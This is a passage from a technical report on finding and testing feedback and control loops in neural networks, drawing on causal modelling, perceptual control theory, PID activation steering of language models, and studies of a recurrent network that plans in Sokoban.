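Published work applying these methods to recurrent models has mostly traced information forwards. *Towards Universality* studied how Mamba continues a repeated pattern, predicting B after the second A in text of the form "A B … A". It patched the recurrent state just before the second A, one layer at a time, and blocked the effect from travelling through the other recurrent states. Patching layer 17 reduced the score for B most, and patching layer 20 had a weaker effect. The experiment located where the model stores the pair until the second A appears.

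Mamba is a poor place to look for richer loops. At each token, a Mamba layer multiplies every entry of its state by a factor between 0 and 1, set by the layer's current input, and then adds new information. Entries of one state do not drive each other, and upper layers do not drive lower ones. Apart from the loop through the generated text, merging the copies would therefore leave only connections from an entry to itself, which store information and let it fade. A plain recurrent network can have richer loops because any unit can drive any other.

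### A loop of two variables

A pair of variables is enough to show what the final cut should reveal. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of methods for inferring causes from data, uses the pair

*X* = *aY* + *e*₁ and *Y* = *bX* + *e*₂,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are outside influences, or noise. Let *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.8. An increase in *X* lowers *Y*, and the lower *Y* pulls *X* back down, so this is negative feedback with a loop gain of *ab* = −0.4.

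Suppose an experimenter applies a constant push of 1 to *X*, with *e*₂ at zero and both variables starting at zero. If each variable responds to the other after a one-step delay, *X* takes the values 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.76 and 0.76 and approaches 1/(1 − *ab*) = 0.71. If the experimenter holds *Y* at zero, *X* stays at 1. The loop therefore lowers the final value of *X* by 0.29.

Holding *Y* fixed also stops it from affecting anything else, such as *W*, a third variable in Ni's example that depends on *Y*. To cut only the return connection from *Y* to *X*, the experimenter runs the network once without the push and records *Y* at every step. The experimenter then runs it again with the push, giving *X* the recorded values of *Y* and all other components the current ones. *X* again stays at 1, but *Y* now responds and settles at −0.8. If *W* is the behaviour under study, this is the fairer test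 of the loop.

Observation without intervention gives a very different picture. Suppose *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and equally variable, and stay constant while each pair settles. Someone who records many settled pairs and fits a line predicting *Y* from *X* gets a slope of

(*a* + *b*) / (1 + *a*²) = −0.24,

although the true weight *b* is −0.8. The fitted slope mixes the effect of *X* on *Y* with the effect of *Y* on *X*. Predicting *X* from *Y* is worse still. It gives −0.18, when the true weight is +0.5, so even the sign is wrong. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.8, the two effects would cancel, and a strongly coupled pair would show no correlation at all.

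Intervening on *X* removes the problem. If the experimenter holds *X* at various values, *X* no longer depends on *Y*, and the slope of *Y* against *X* is exactly −0.8. Holding *Y* at various values gives a slope of 0.5 for *X* against *Y*. The product of the two slopes is the loop gain, so the experimenter can calculate it without observing the closed loop.

### Replacing a value once and holding it

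Patching a recurrent network can mean changing a value at one step or holding it fixed at every step, and these are different experiments. If the pair is at rest at zero and *X* is set to 1 for a single step, then left to evolve, *X* goes through 1, 0, −0.4, 0 and 0.16. The change returns every two steps, multiplied by −0.4 each time, so a single replacement reveals the loop's delay, sign and gain.

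Holding *X* at 1 hides the feedback to *X*, because the experimenter overwrites whatever comes back, but it still shows the full forward effect on *Y*. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) describes such a hold as an added negative feedback loop that pulls the variable towards its target value, with a strength that grows without limit. Holding a variable therefore replaces the network's own regulation of it with perfect regulation by the experimenter.

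*BACKSHIFT* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes "surgical" interventions, which disconnect a variable from its causes, from "shift" interventions, which add something to the variable and leave its causes in place. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) treats both as special cases of one formula, in which the experimenter multiplies a variable's usual update by one number and adds another. Multiplying by zero holds the variable at the added number, and multiplying by one gives a shift, such as a constant push. The loop can counteract a shift but not a hold, because a shift leaves the variable's causes in place.

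| Experiment on the pair | *X* ends at | *Y* ends at | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 1 on *X* | 0.71 | −0.57 | Response with the loop closed |
| Same push, *Y* held at 0 | 1 | 0 | Response with *Y* silenced |
| Same push, connection from *Y* to *X* cut | 1 | −0.8 | Response with the loop open |
| *X* held at 1 | 1 | −0.8 | Effect of *X* on *Y* |
| *X* set to 1 for one step | 0, after swings | 0, after swings | Delay, sign and gain of the loop |

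Experiments on language models fall into the same groups. Patching one activation at one token position is a single replacement. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, and it is a constant push if it continues at every token. Fixing an internal feature at a set level throughout the text is a hold. A model that resists a constant push may still yield to a hold, because the hold would override any feedback.

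### When the equations have a settled answer

The equations for *X* and *Y* do not include time. One can read them as a causal model by taking them to describe the values the system settles on. An intervention then shows how those values change. Ni writes the general linear case as *X* = *BX* + *e*, where *X* is now a list of variables and *B* is the matrix of connection weights. The equation has exactly one solution if the matrix *I* − *B* has an inverse, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the two-variable case, this requires only that *ab* is not 1.

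The equations can have a solution that the system never reaches. If all variables update together in steps, they converge from every starting point only if the spectral radius of *B* is below 1, which for the pair means that *ab* lies between −1 and 1. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −4, the loop gain is −2. Solving the equations gives *X* = 0.33 after a push of 1, but when the network runs in steps, *X* swings further and further from that value, like the thermostat with too much gain for its delay.

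The same pair of equations settles if each variable moves only halfway towards its new value at each step. The swings then shrink by about 13 per cent per step, and *X* reaches 0.33. Ni shows more generally that changing the speeds at which variables adjust does not move the equilibrium, provided the system still converges. Researchers therefore cannot tell from recordings of settled states how fast the loop works or how close it is to instability.

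Settled values also do not show which equation determines which variable. With a push of 1 on *X*, the original pair is *X* = 0.5*Y* + 1 and *Y* = −0.8*X*. Solving each equation for the other variable gives *Y* = 2*X* − 2 and *X* = −1.25*Y*, which have the same solution. But if *X* is held at 1, *Y* settles at −0.8 under the original pair and at 0 under the rearranged pair. For this reason, Mooij and colleagues label every equilibrium equation with the variable it determines. Stability can sometimes identify the correct pair without an experiment. The rearranged loop has a gain of −2.5 and would not converge in steps, so if the system does settle in steps, only the original pair is possible. Ni reports that stability leaves only one candidate in linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and non-overlapping cycles.

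An equilibrium model would not describe the motion of a system that never settles. Mooij and colleagues give the example of the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey, whose populations keep oscillating around an equilibrium. A recurrent network that produces a rhythm is another example.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that a stable system with overlapping cycles can become unstable when an intervention blocks some of them. Suppose *X* is in a positive loop through *Y* with a gain of 1.5 and a negative loop through *Z* with a gain of −1. A deviation in *X* from equilibrium then shrinks by half every two steps, since 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If an experimenter cuts the connection from *Z* back to *X*, the deviation instead grows by half every two steps. When a network becomes unstable after a cut, the cut may have removed the loop that kept it stable, or it may have pushed the network into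 a state it never normally reaches.

Saha and colleagues prove that if one update always brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion, the equations have a unique solution, and they still have one after any number of variables are shifted, held constant or scaled down. A trained network with several attractors for the same input cannot meet this strict condition.

### False connections in recorded activity

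Neuroscientists usually cannot read the connections in a brain circuit directly, so they try to infer them from recorded activity. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that when neurons influence each other strongly, even sophisticated methods tend to report connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but not connected. Activity in such a network spreads through many indirect routes, and an inference method has to attribute the correlation to those routes rather than to a direct connection.

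Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) stresses that the bias in circuit inference remains however much data is collected, even if the recording covers every neuron. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) traces the error to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the statistical model the analyst fits, which is hard to avoid with real brains. Das and Fiete propose a simple intervention, in which an input suppresses the network and pushes its activity far from equilibrium. Inference from the activity that follows could be less biased.

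Conclusions about the *X*–*Y* pair depend on the model of time. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ take new random values at every step, instead of staying constant while the pair settles, the simultaneous values of *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated. An analyst who assumed the values had settled would conclude that the variables were unrelated. But predicting *Y* from *X* one step earlier recovers the weight of −0.8 exactly. This works here because the analyst knows the delay, has recorded both variables and has chosen the right form of equation.

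Later simulations show that connections can sometimes be inferred despite strong recurrence. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) recovered connection strengths in a simulated network with correlations of 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. But *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) found that, in simulated cultures of neurons, reconstruction worked best at an intermediate level of activity and even then matched the actual connections only partially.

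Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, so they don't need to infer individual connections. But correlations can still mislead them about more abstract variables. For example, a language model's confidence and the length of its answer might rise and fall together, though no single weight links them. Inferring a feedback loop from that correlation alone would be risky, because the regression on the *X*–*Y* pair shows that such an inference can get even the sign of the effect wrong.

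### Scoring a claimed circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* counts a circuit as faithful if the model still performs the task when the researcher corrupts every edge outside it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which seeks circuits with provable guarantees, treats a circuit as a function of both the input and the values to which the researcher has fixed the rest of the network, so a faithfulness score is always relative to those values.

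A test of a supposed loop also has to run for at least one full trip around it. In the *X*–*Y* pair, the value of *Y* one step after a push on *X* depends only on the connection from *X* to *Y*, so a circuit that left out the return connection would still predict that value perfectly. The omission makes no difference until the signal gets back to *X*, two steps after the push. If part of the return path lies outside the proposed circuit, holding the outside components fixed accidentally cuts the loop.

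Most published scores are averages over a sample of inputs and interventions, often without a margin of error. Asiaee proposes to state the population behind each average and to attach a guarantee to it. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives the number of tests that an estimate requires:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. An error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 tests, and an error of at most 0.01 takes about 18,400.

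This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people check their results along the way and stop when they look convincing, which makes it more likely that a chance result is reported as a finding. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are margins of error that remain valid however often one looks. These margins are wider at first. After 738 tests, the simplest version has a margin of about 0.11 instead of 0.05. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary cut the number of tests required by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments on networks trained on handwritten digits and on a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

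The method also lets a researcher concentrate on likely failures without distorting the average. The researcher weights each test by its intervention's share of the stated population, divided by that intervention's share of the tests. If a type of intervention makes up 1 per cent of the population but half of the tests, each of those tests has a weight of 0.02.

A claim about an explanation should specify the population of interventions it covers. Asiaee gives the example of swapping internal values between two runs, where swapping each value with a probability of 0.1 tests the explanation under mild disturbance and a probability of 0.5 tests it under severe disturbance. A high score on the first test does not support a claim about the second. For a loop, the definition of the population has to include the size and duration of the pushes. A loop that removes 29 per cent of a small push may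 remove none of a push large enough to saturate its units, and an average over small pushes would not reveal this, however narrow its margin of error.

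## How can one show that a loop regulates something?

A network can have a return path that doesn't hold anything steady. The sentiment networks described earlier have one, but when their state is pushed along the line attractor, it stays at its new position. To show that a loop regulates a variable, an experimenter has to disturb that variable and establish that the network opposes the disturbance because the variable has moved. William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, developed a procedure for doing this with people and animals. It also applies to networks because it assumes nothing about the inside of the system.

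### The test for the controlled variable

Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, sets out the test roughly as follows:

1. Name a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how far a known disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves. Powers looks for an effect at least ten times smaller than the prediction.
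4. Trace the opposing influence to the system's own action.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, and apply the disturbance again.

If the opposition disappears at step 5, the system was controlling the variable. If it continues, the experimenter chose the wrong variable. The setpoint is the value the variable keeps returning to.

The factor of ten identifies only strong control. The thermostat with *K* = 0.5 would fail at step 3 even though it removes a third of every push. Someone looking for weak loops in a network therefore needs a lower threshold and a good estimate of measurement error.

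Powers (1978) tried the method on people in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. A practised subject used a handle to keep a cursor level with a row of dots. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the cursor's position, and the subject could detect the disturbance only by watching the cursor. The cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of its full range, while the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance. The correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, but the cursor's correlation with either was normally below 0.1.

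The subject had only the cursor to go by, yet its position hardly predicted what the subject did. For the same reason, a researcher who ranked a network's internal variables by how well they predict its output would probably put a tightly controlled variable near the bottom.

In another experiment, the screen had four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved the odd-numbered cursors one way and the even-numbered ones the other, and the subject chose one to hold still. Powers compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if handle and disturbance were unrelated. His index is zero if the two match and negative if the cursor varies less than expected. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones scored from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to zero only in runs of ten minutes, so an uncontrolled cursor can appear weakly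 controlled in a short run. Covering the controlled cursor with card ended the control, and covering the others had no effect.

Subjects could also use the handle to keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. Powers counted 16 such quantities, only one of which a subject could control at a time. To tell which of two quantities a subject is controlling, the experimenter needs a disturbance that affects one and not the other. Pushing cursors 1 and 4 up together, for example, leaves the gap between them unchanged. The subject then has to move the handle to control cursor 1, but not to control the gap.

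Even a clear response to a disturbance may reveal little about the controller. In an experiment by Powers, subjects moved a cursor with a handle, and the computer inserted a nonlinear function between the handle and its effect on the cursor. The handle's response to the disturbance then followed the inverse of that function, and most subjects noticed no difference. Similarly, if a network steers a simulated vehicle, a clear response curve might reflect the simulator's physics rather than the network itself.

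### Three systems under the same push

Comparing three systems under the same constant push shows why step 5 is needed. Let *y* be a variable's departure from its setpoint, *d* the push and *u* the correction, so that *y* = *d* − *u*. The systems differ only in how they set *u*.

Proportional control sets *u* = 0.5*y* and leaves 0.67 of a push of 1, as in the thermostat example. Integral control accumulates the error, here at a rate of 0.5:

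*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + 0.5*y*ₜ.

If *u* starts at zero, *y* is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and keeps halving toward zero. The correction keeps changing while any error remains, so it can settle only when the error is zero. Feedforward compensation sets *u* to a sensor's reading of the push, like the heating with the outdoor thermometer.

| System | *y* after the usual push | *y* after a push that enters past the feedforward sensor | *y* after the usual push, measurement of *y* cut | Shift in *y* when its measurement reads 1 too high |
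|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, *K* = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Integral, rate 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Feedforward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the usual push, integral control and feedforward compensation both end at zero, and proportional control looks like the worst regulator of the three. The differences between them appear in the other columns.

The experimenter should cut the integral controller's measurement before applying the push. If the experimenter waits until the controller has settled, *u* stays at 1 and keeps cancelling the old push, so the cut seems to have no effect until a new push arrives.

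The last column covers falsifying the loop's measurement, which has the same effect as changing its setpoint. For example, warming a thermostat's sensor by one degree makes the room colder, just as lowering the dial would. This substitute is useful in a trained network because the setpoint may be spread over many weights, so there may be no single value to change.

The standard formula for a closed loop, given by Moore, predicts the size of this shift. The controlled variable moves by a fraction *G*/(1 + *HG*) of any change in the setpoint, where *G* is the gain of the controller and the system it acts on, and *H* is the gain of the measurement. With *G* = *K* and *H* = 1, the fraction is *K*/(1 + *K*), or 0.33 for the proportional controller. The fraction of a push that remains is 1/(1 + *K*), or 0.67. These two fractions add up to 1, so an experimenter who has measured how much of a push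 remains can predict how closely the loop will follow a new setpoint.

Engineers often combine proportional and integral control with a third term, derivative control, which responds to how fast the error is changing. In steps, the correction is

*u*ₜ = *K*ₚ*e*ₜ + *K*ᵢ(sum of past errors) + *K*d(*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁),

where *e* is the error that the controller measures. The proportional term reacts at once and the integral term removes what remains, but accumulated error can carry the variable past its setpoint. If the integral controller above accumulates at a rate of 1.5, *y* goes through 1, −0.5 and 0.25. The derivative term eases the correction off while the error is shrinking, which limits such overshoot in systems that are slow to respond. Moore notes that engineers can often set the integral and derivative gains to zero.

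A system that updates in steps can control strongly if each correction moves only part of the way to its target. The lagging thermostat with *K* = 2 swung ever more widely, but if its correction moves a third of the way at each step, *y* drops from 1 to 0.33 in one step and stays there. Powers derives the best fraction as 1/(1 + *K*) and shows that at twice that fraction the swings never die out. He estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised subjects, which would require a fraction of about 3 per cent in a stepwise model.

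### Checks that separate regulation from its imitations

The comparison suggests four checks for a network:

1. A constant push moves the variable less than it would without the suspected correction.
2. The correction responds to the variable's measured error, wherever the push enters.
3. Cutting the path from the variable to the correction removes the opposition.
4. Changing the setpoint, or falsifying the measurement, moves the variable by the amount that the loop gain predicts.

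Feedforward compensation passes only the first check. Cutting the path from its disturbance sensor would remove the opposition, so the third check has to target the path that starts at the variable itself. LayerNorm also passes the first check for changes of scale, which it cancels without a return path.

A saturated unit can look very well regulated because its output barely changes under small pushes. The unit in the patching example has output tanh(*z*), with *z* = 3. Raising *z* by 1 changes the output by only 0.004, but lowering *z* by 3 brings the output to zero. A large push might also move a regulated variable, since its controller can saturate too. Unlike the tanh unit, though, a regulated variable has a return path, and cutting that path would change the variable's response to small pushes.

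Some variables hardly move because the push never reaches them. Adding a vector to a network's activations has no effect if later components do not respond to that direction. In such cases, the prediction at step 2 of Powers's test is wrong. A researcher can avoid this error by first cutting the suspected return path and recording how far the same push moves the variable. If the variable is simply insensitive to the push, it will move just as little with the path cut.

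Passive decay is easy to confuse with integral control. Suppose a unit keeps half of its value at each step. After a single push of 1, it goes through 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the same values the integral controller produces under a constant push. If the push of 1 continues at every step, the unit climbs to 2, while the integral controller returns to 0. A unit's return to 0 after a single push is therefore weak evidence of regulation, and most tests should use a sustained push.

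The checks can also miss real control. If two loops regulate the same variable, cutting one may leave the other to provide most of the opposition, and the third check will seem to fail. If opposition survives a cut, researchers should look for a second path before concluding that the mechanism is feedforward.

### What perfect regulation requires inside

Control theory also places limits on what a successful regulator can look like inside. Francis and Wonham (1976), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proved such a result for linear systems. It applies to a regulator that meets three conditions:

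- The whole system settles.
- The error falls exactly to zero for every disturbance of a given type, such as every constant push or every wave of a certain frequency.
- The error still falls to zero after small changes in the system's parameters.

Any such regulator must measure the regulated variable, and its loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

For a constant push, each value in that process equals the last. The integral controller contains this process because, when the error is zero, its update is *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ, so it can hold whatever correction it has reached. Exact feedforward compensation also leaves no error, but it fails the third condition because it depends on its calibration.

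To cancel a push that alternates between 1 and −1, a controller needs a copy of that alternation. The integral controller lacks one and leaves an error that alternates between 1.33 and −1.33, which is larger than the error without control. The update *u*ₜ₊₁ = −*u*ₜ − 0.5*y*ₜ removes the error by halving its size at each step, so *y* goes through 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. Even when the error is zero, this controller reverses its correction at every step, matching the push.

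A researcher can use the principle to look for specific eigenvalues. A controller that cancels constant pushes has an eigenvalue of 1, and one that cancels a regular wave has a pair of complex eigenvalues at the wave's frequency. But the researcher has to open the loop first. The integral controller's eigenvalue is 1 when *y* is held fixed, but closing the loop changes the update to *u*ₜ₊₁ = 0.5*u*ₜ + 0.5*d*, which has an eigenvalue of 0.5. A researcher who ran fixed-point analysis on the intact network would see only a quickly fading pattern and miss the accumulator.

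Once the loop has settled, *u* equals *d*, so the activity of a network with integral control encodes the size of the push, even if the network has no sensor for the push. A researcher could try to decode that size from the activity.

Neither sign is conclusive. The sentiment networks have an eigenvalue close to 1 but use it to count words. Conversely, a network may regulate well without meeting the principle's conditions. If the integral controller loses 1 per cent of its correction at each step, it leaves about 2 per cent of a constant push uncorrected, which training might never penalise. The linear theory also describes a trained network only near a particular operating point.

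### The good regulator theorem

In the better-known *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible has the same structure as the system it regulates. If this held for trained networks, good regulation alone would show that a network contains a model of its surroundings.

The theorem applies more narrowly than the paper's title implies. The system takes one of several states at random, the regulator chooses an action, and the two together determine an outcome. A successful regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. A simple regulator adds no unnecessary randomness. If a regulator is both successful and simple, its action is a fixed function of the system's state. For example, the best regulator of a room's temperature might heat the room in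 cold weather, do nothing in mild weather and cool it in hot weather. Even this mapping from three states to three actions is a "model" in the theorem's sense.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth objects that the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from partial information. In his reading, Conant and Ashby show that an optimal regulator without needless noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it. Equivalent regulators can work differently inside, so the proof gives no reason to expect a reconstruction in any particular network. At most, it suggests checking, by observing the network's behavior, whether it always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

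The theorem has little to do with feedback either. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* illustrates it with a thermostat that measures random fluctuations in the external temperature, an example of what this report calls feedforward compensation.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A regulator that always kept the room at 40 degrees would score as well as one that always kept it at 20, since both outcomes are perfectly predictable. The theorem has no setpoint, so it can't be used to identify which value, if any, a network regulates toward.

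Wentworth offers a modified theorem in which an optimal minimal regulator must build an internal model. The regulator must pass its observations through a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces, so the memory has to keep whatever any of those tasks might require. It would make sense to look for an estimate of the system's condition in the hidden state of a recurrent network trained this way, whereas a thermostat has only one task and needs no such estimate.

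In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the original theorem does not generalise easily. In their version, whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. Because this holds for every successful regulator, it cannot help a researcher distinguish a network that stores an explicit estimate from one that does not.

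### A steering method designed as a controller

The checks are easier to judge on a system whose design is known. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies control theory to steering language models. A common way to obtain a steering vector is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. The paper treats the layers as time steps and this difference, *r*(*k*) at layer *k*, as the error, so adding a multiple of it is proportional control.

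On this view, ordinary steering should leave some error behind. In one dimension, and with layers that pass the error on unchanged, their equation reduces to

*e*(*k* + 1) = (1 − *K*ₚ)*e*(*k*) + *w*,

where *w* is a disturbance that represents differences among the prompts. With *K*ₚ = 0.5 and a constant *w* of 0.1, the error settles at 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add the other two terms:

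*u*(*k*) = *K*ₚ*r*(*k*) + *K*ᵢ[*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k* − 1)] + *K*d[*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k* − 1)].

They tested the idea on an untrained model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by tracking how much of the initial average error remained at each layer. As control theory predicts, the error levelled off above zero under proportional steering, came close to zero after a large overshoot when they added the integral term, and overshot less when they added the derivative term.

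The error in these formulas is an average over training prompts, which the researchers compute beforehand. In the version they favour, they steer the early layers, measure the average error that remains at the next layer, and use it to set the next vector. Feedback therefore shapes the vectors during construction. In the versions that add a vector, the vectors then stay fixed, whatever the current prompt does to the model's activations. If a vector corrects an average error of 1, a prompt with an error of 1.5 still has an error of 0.5. Because a new disturbance during use does not change the correction, this kind of steering fails the second check, even though its inventors describe it as a closed-loop design.

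It can still be a better way to choose vectors. Nguyen and colleagues tested two open models on 1,000 prompts. On Gemma2-2B, a classifier labelled 4.17 per cent of the original model's outputs as toxic, compared with 0.68 per cent under the best earlier steering method and 0.51 per cent under the new one. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.80, 1.21 and 0.72 per cent. The reported margins for the two steering methods overlap on both models. Both models became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

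Directional ablation, which Nguyen and colleagues also class as proportional control, subtracts whatever part of the current activation lies along a chosen direction. If a disturbance adds 2 along that direction before the subtraction, the method subtracts 2 more. The direction is fixed beforehand, but the size of the correction depends on the current measurement, with a setpoint of zero. Repeating the subtraction at every layer creates a control loop if one treats the layers as time steps.

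Nguyen and colleagues also describe two earlier methods that respond to the model's current state. Each time the model generates a token, Linear Semantic Control projects the activations into a region considered safe. RE-CONTROL learns to estimate the value of a hidden state and adjusts the state during use to increase that value. In all these cases, researchers add the controller, so its success does not show that the language model had a control loop of its own.

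## What loops have been found in networks trained to act?

Researchers built the steering controllers described above by hand, but a network that learns to act by trial and reward can develop loops on its own, either in its hidden state or through its actions' effects on its environment. The main example in this section is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

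### A plan in the hidden state

The network, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. Every layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the level. Small sets of weights called kernels link each square to its neighbours, and the same kernels apply at every square.

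The network trained for 2 billion moves on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost 0.1 for every move. The training included no model of the game and no instruction to plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its future moves in the hidden state, where a researcher can read them directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "box-right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right from that square. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions.

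The kernels between these channels build the plan. The picture of the board first activates a few squares beside each box and target. Forward kernels then extend a path from the box, one square at a time, and backward kernels extend another from the target. Other kernels let a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the extension. A path's activation at one tick helps determine its activation at the next, so this loop closes inside the network.

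One of the paper's examples, on a 20 × 20 board, shows the network revising a plan:

1. During the first few moves, one path grows forwards from the box and another grows backwards from the target.
2. The backward path reaches a junction, where it can continue upwards or turn left. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the upward route wins and suppresses the alternative.
3. The path reaches a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall at about the fifth move.
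4. The second wall produces a strong negative value. The kernels that extend a path also carry negative values, so this one spreads back along the path and weakens it.
5. At the junction, the upward route loses strength and the alternative takes over. By move 28, the new path has joined the one from the box.

To test this account, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then stopped backtracking and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49 per cent in channels for imminent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the channels for imminent moves,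 such as the competition between routes.

They tested that competition separately, on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the route with slightly higher activation eliminated the other within two moves. When they set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

Another experiment came close to cutting the loop by erasing what a set of channels had carried over from earlier moves while still letting them respond to the most recent observation.

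| Channels whose memory the researchers erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The loop's strength also matters. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the kernels that update the hidden state were multiplied by 1.2, the plan reached further and the network solved the level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck on a wrong route and activations elsewhere changed rapidly. These results fit a loop whose gain was too low in the original network and too high at 1.4, although the researchers did not measure the gain.

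Together, these experiments are strong evidence of feedback, but they do not establish a control loop. The network keeps changing its plan until the two paths meet, but the experiments do not identify a quantity that the network holds near a setpoint.

Much of the network also remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels. When they tried to predict channel activity from the board and the future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels but only 0.48 for the channels that combine directions. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their predictive model was so simple. They cannot say how the network decides to switch from one box to another, or why a seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes the network's plan. However, an automated version of the analysis found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the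 same design.

### Pacing to gain time

The same group had already found a plan in this network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict from the hidden state which way a box would move from each square. It predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

They then edited the hidden state to change the probe's prediction, and the agent's action changed to match in 49 per cent of cases. The figure was 82 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. When they stopped editing, the network usually abandoned a poor plan they had imposed and formed a better one. This could be regulation, or the network could simply have planned again from the picture of the whole board it receives at every tick.

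The researchers also interrupted the loop through the game by repeatedly showing the network the same picture without carrying out its moves. The plan still became longer and more accurate, so the loop that improves it doesn't depend on feedback from the game. Six of these "thinking steps" at the start of a level increased the success rate by 4.7 per cent.

In ordinary play, the agent often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although each move lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that it gives the network time to compute. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five moves.

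Several results support this explanation. On hard levels, the probe's accuracy score was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in levels where the agent was not pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for 30 moves or more in at least 60 per cent of levels. The walk itself therefore seems to contribute little besides time.

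They also trained new versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The agent stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was lower, but the total number of steps it spent pacing or standing still stayed about the same.

Pacing could be a control loop that delays risky pushes until the plan is good enough. But the same results might appear if the network paced for a few moves on any level that looked difficult, however good its plan was. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could damage the plan halfway through a level and check whether the agent starts pacing again.

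The group's two papers differ on whether the network searches for a plan by comparing alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not, partly because they found no representation of each plan's value. The 2025 paper reports direct competition between routes and presents the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation.

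The better route does not always win this competition. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. It thus seems to prefer whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shorter one. Whether this counts as search depends on how much a search must evaluate the routes it considers.

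### Stable cycles in an agent and its world

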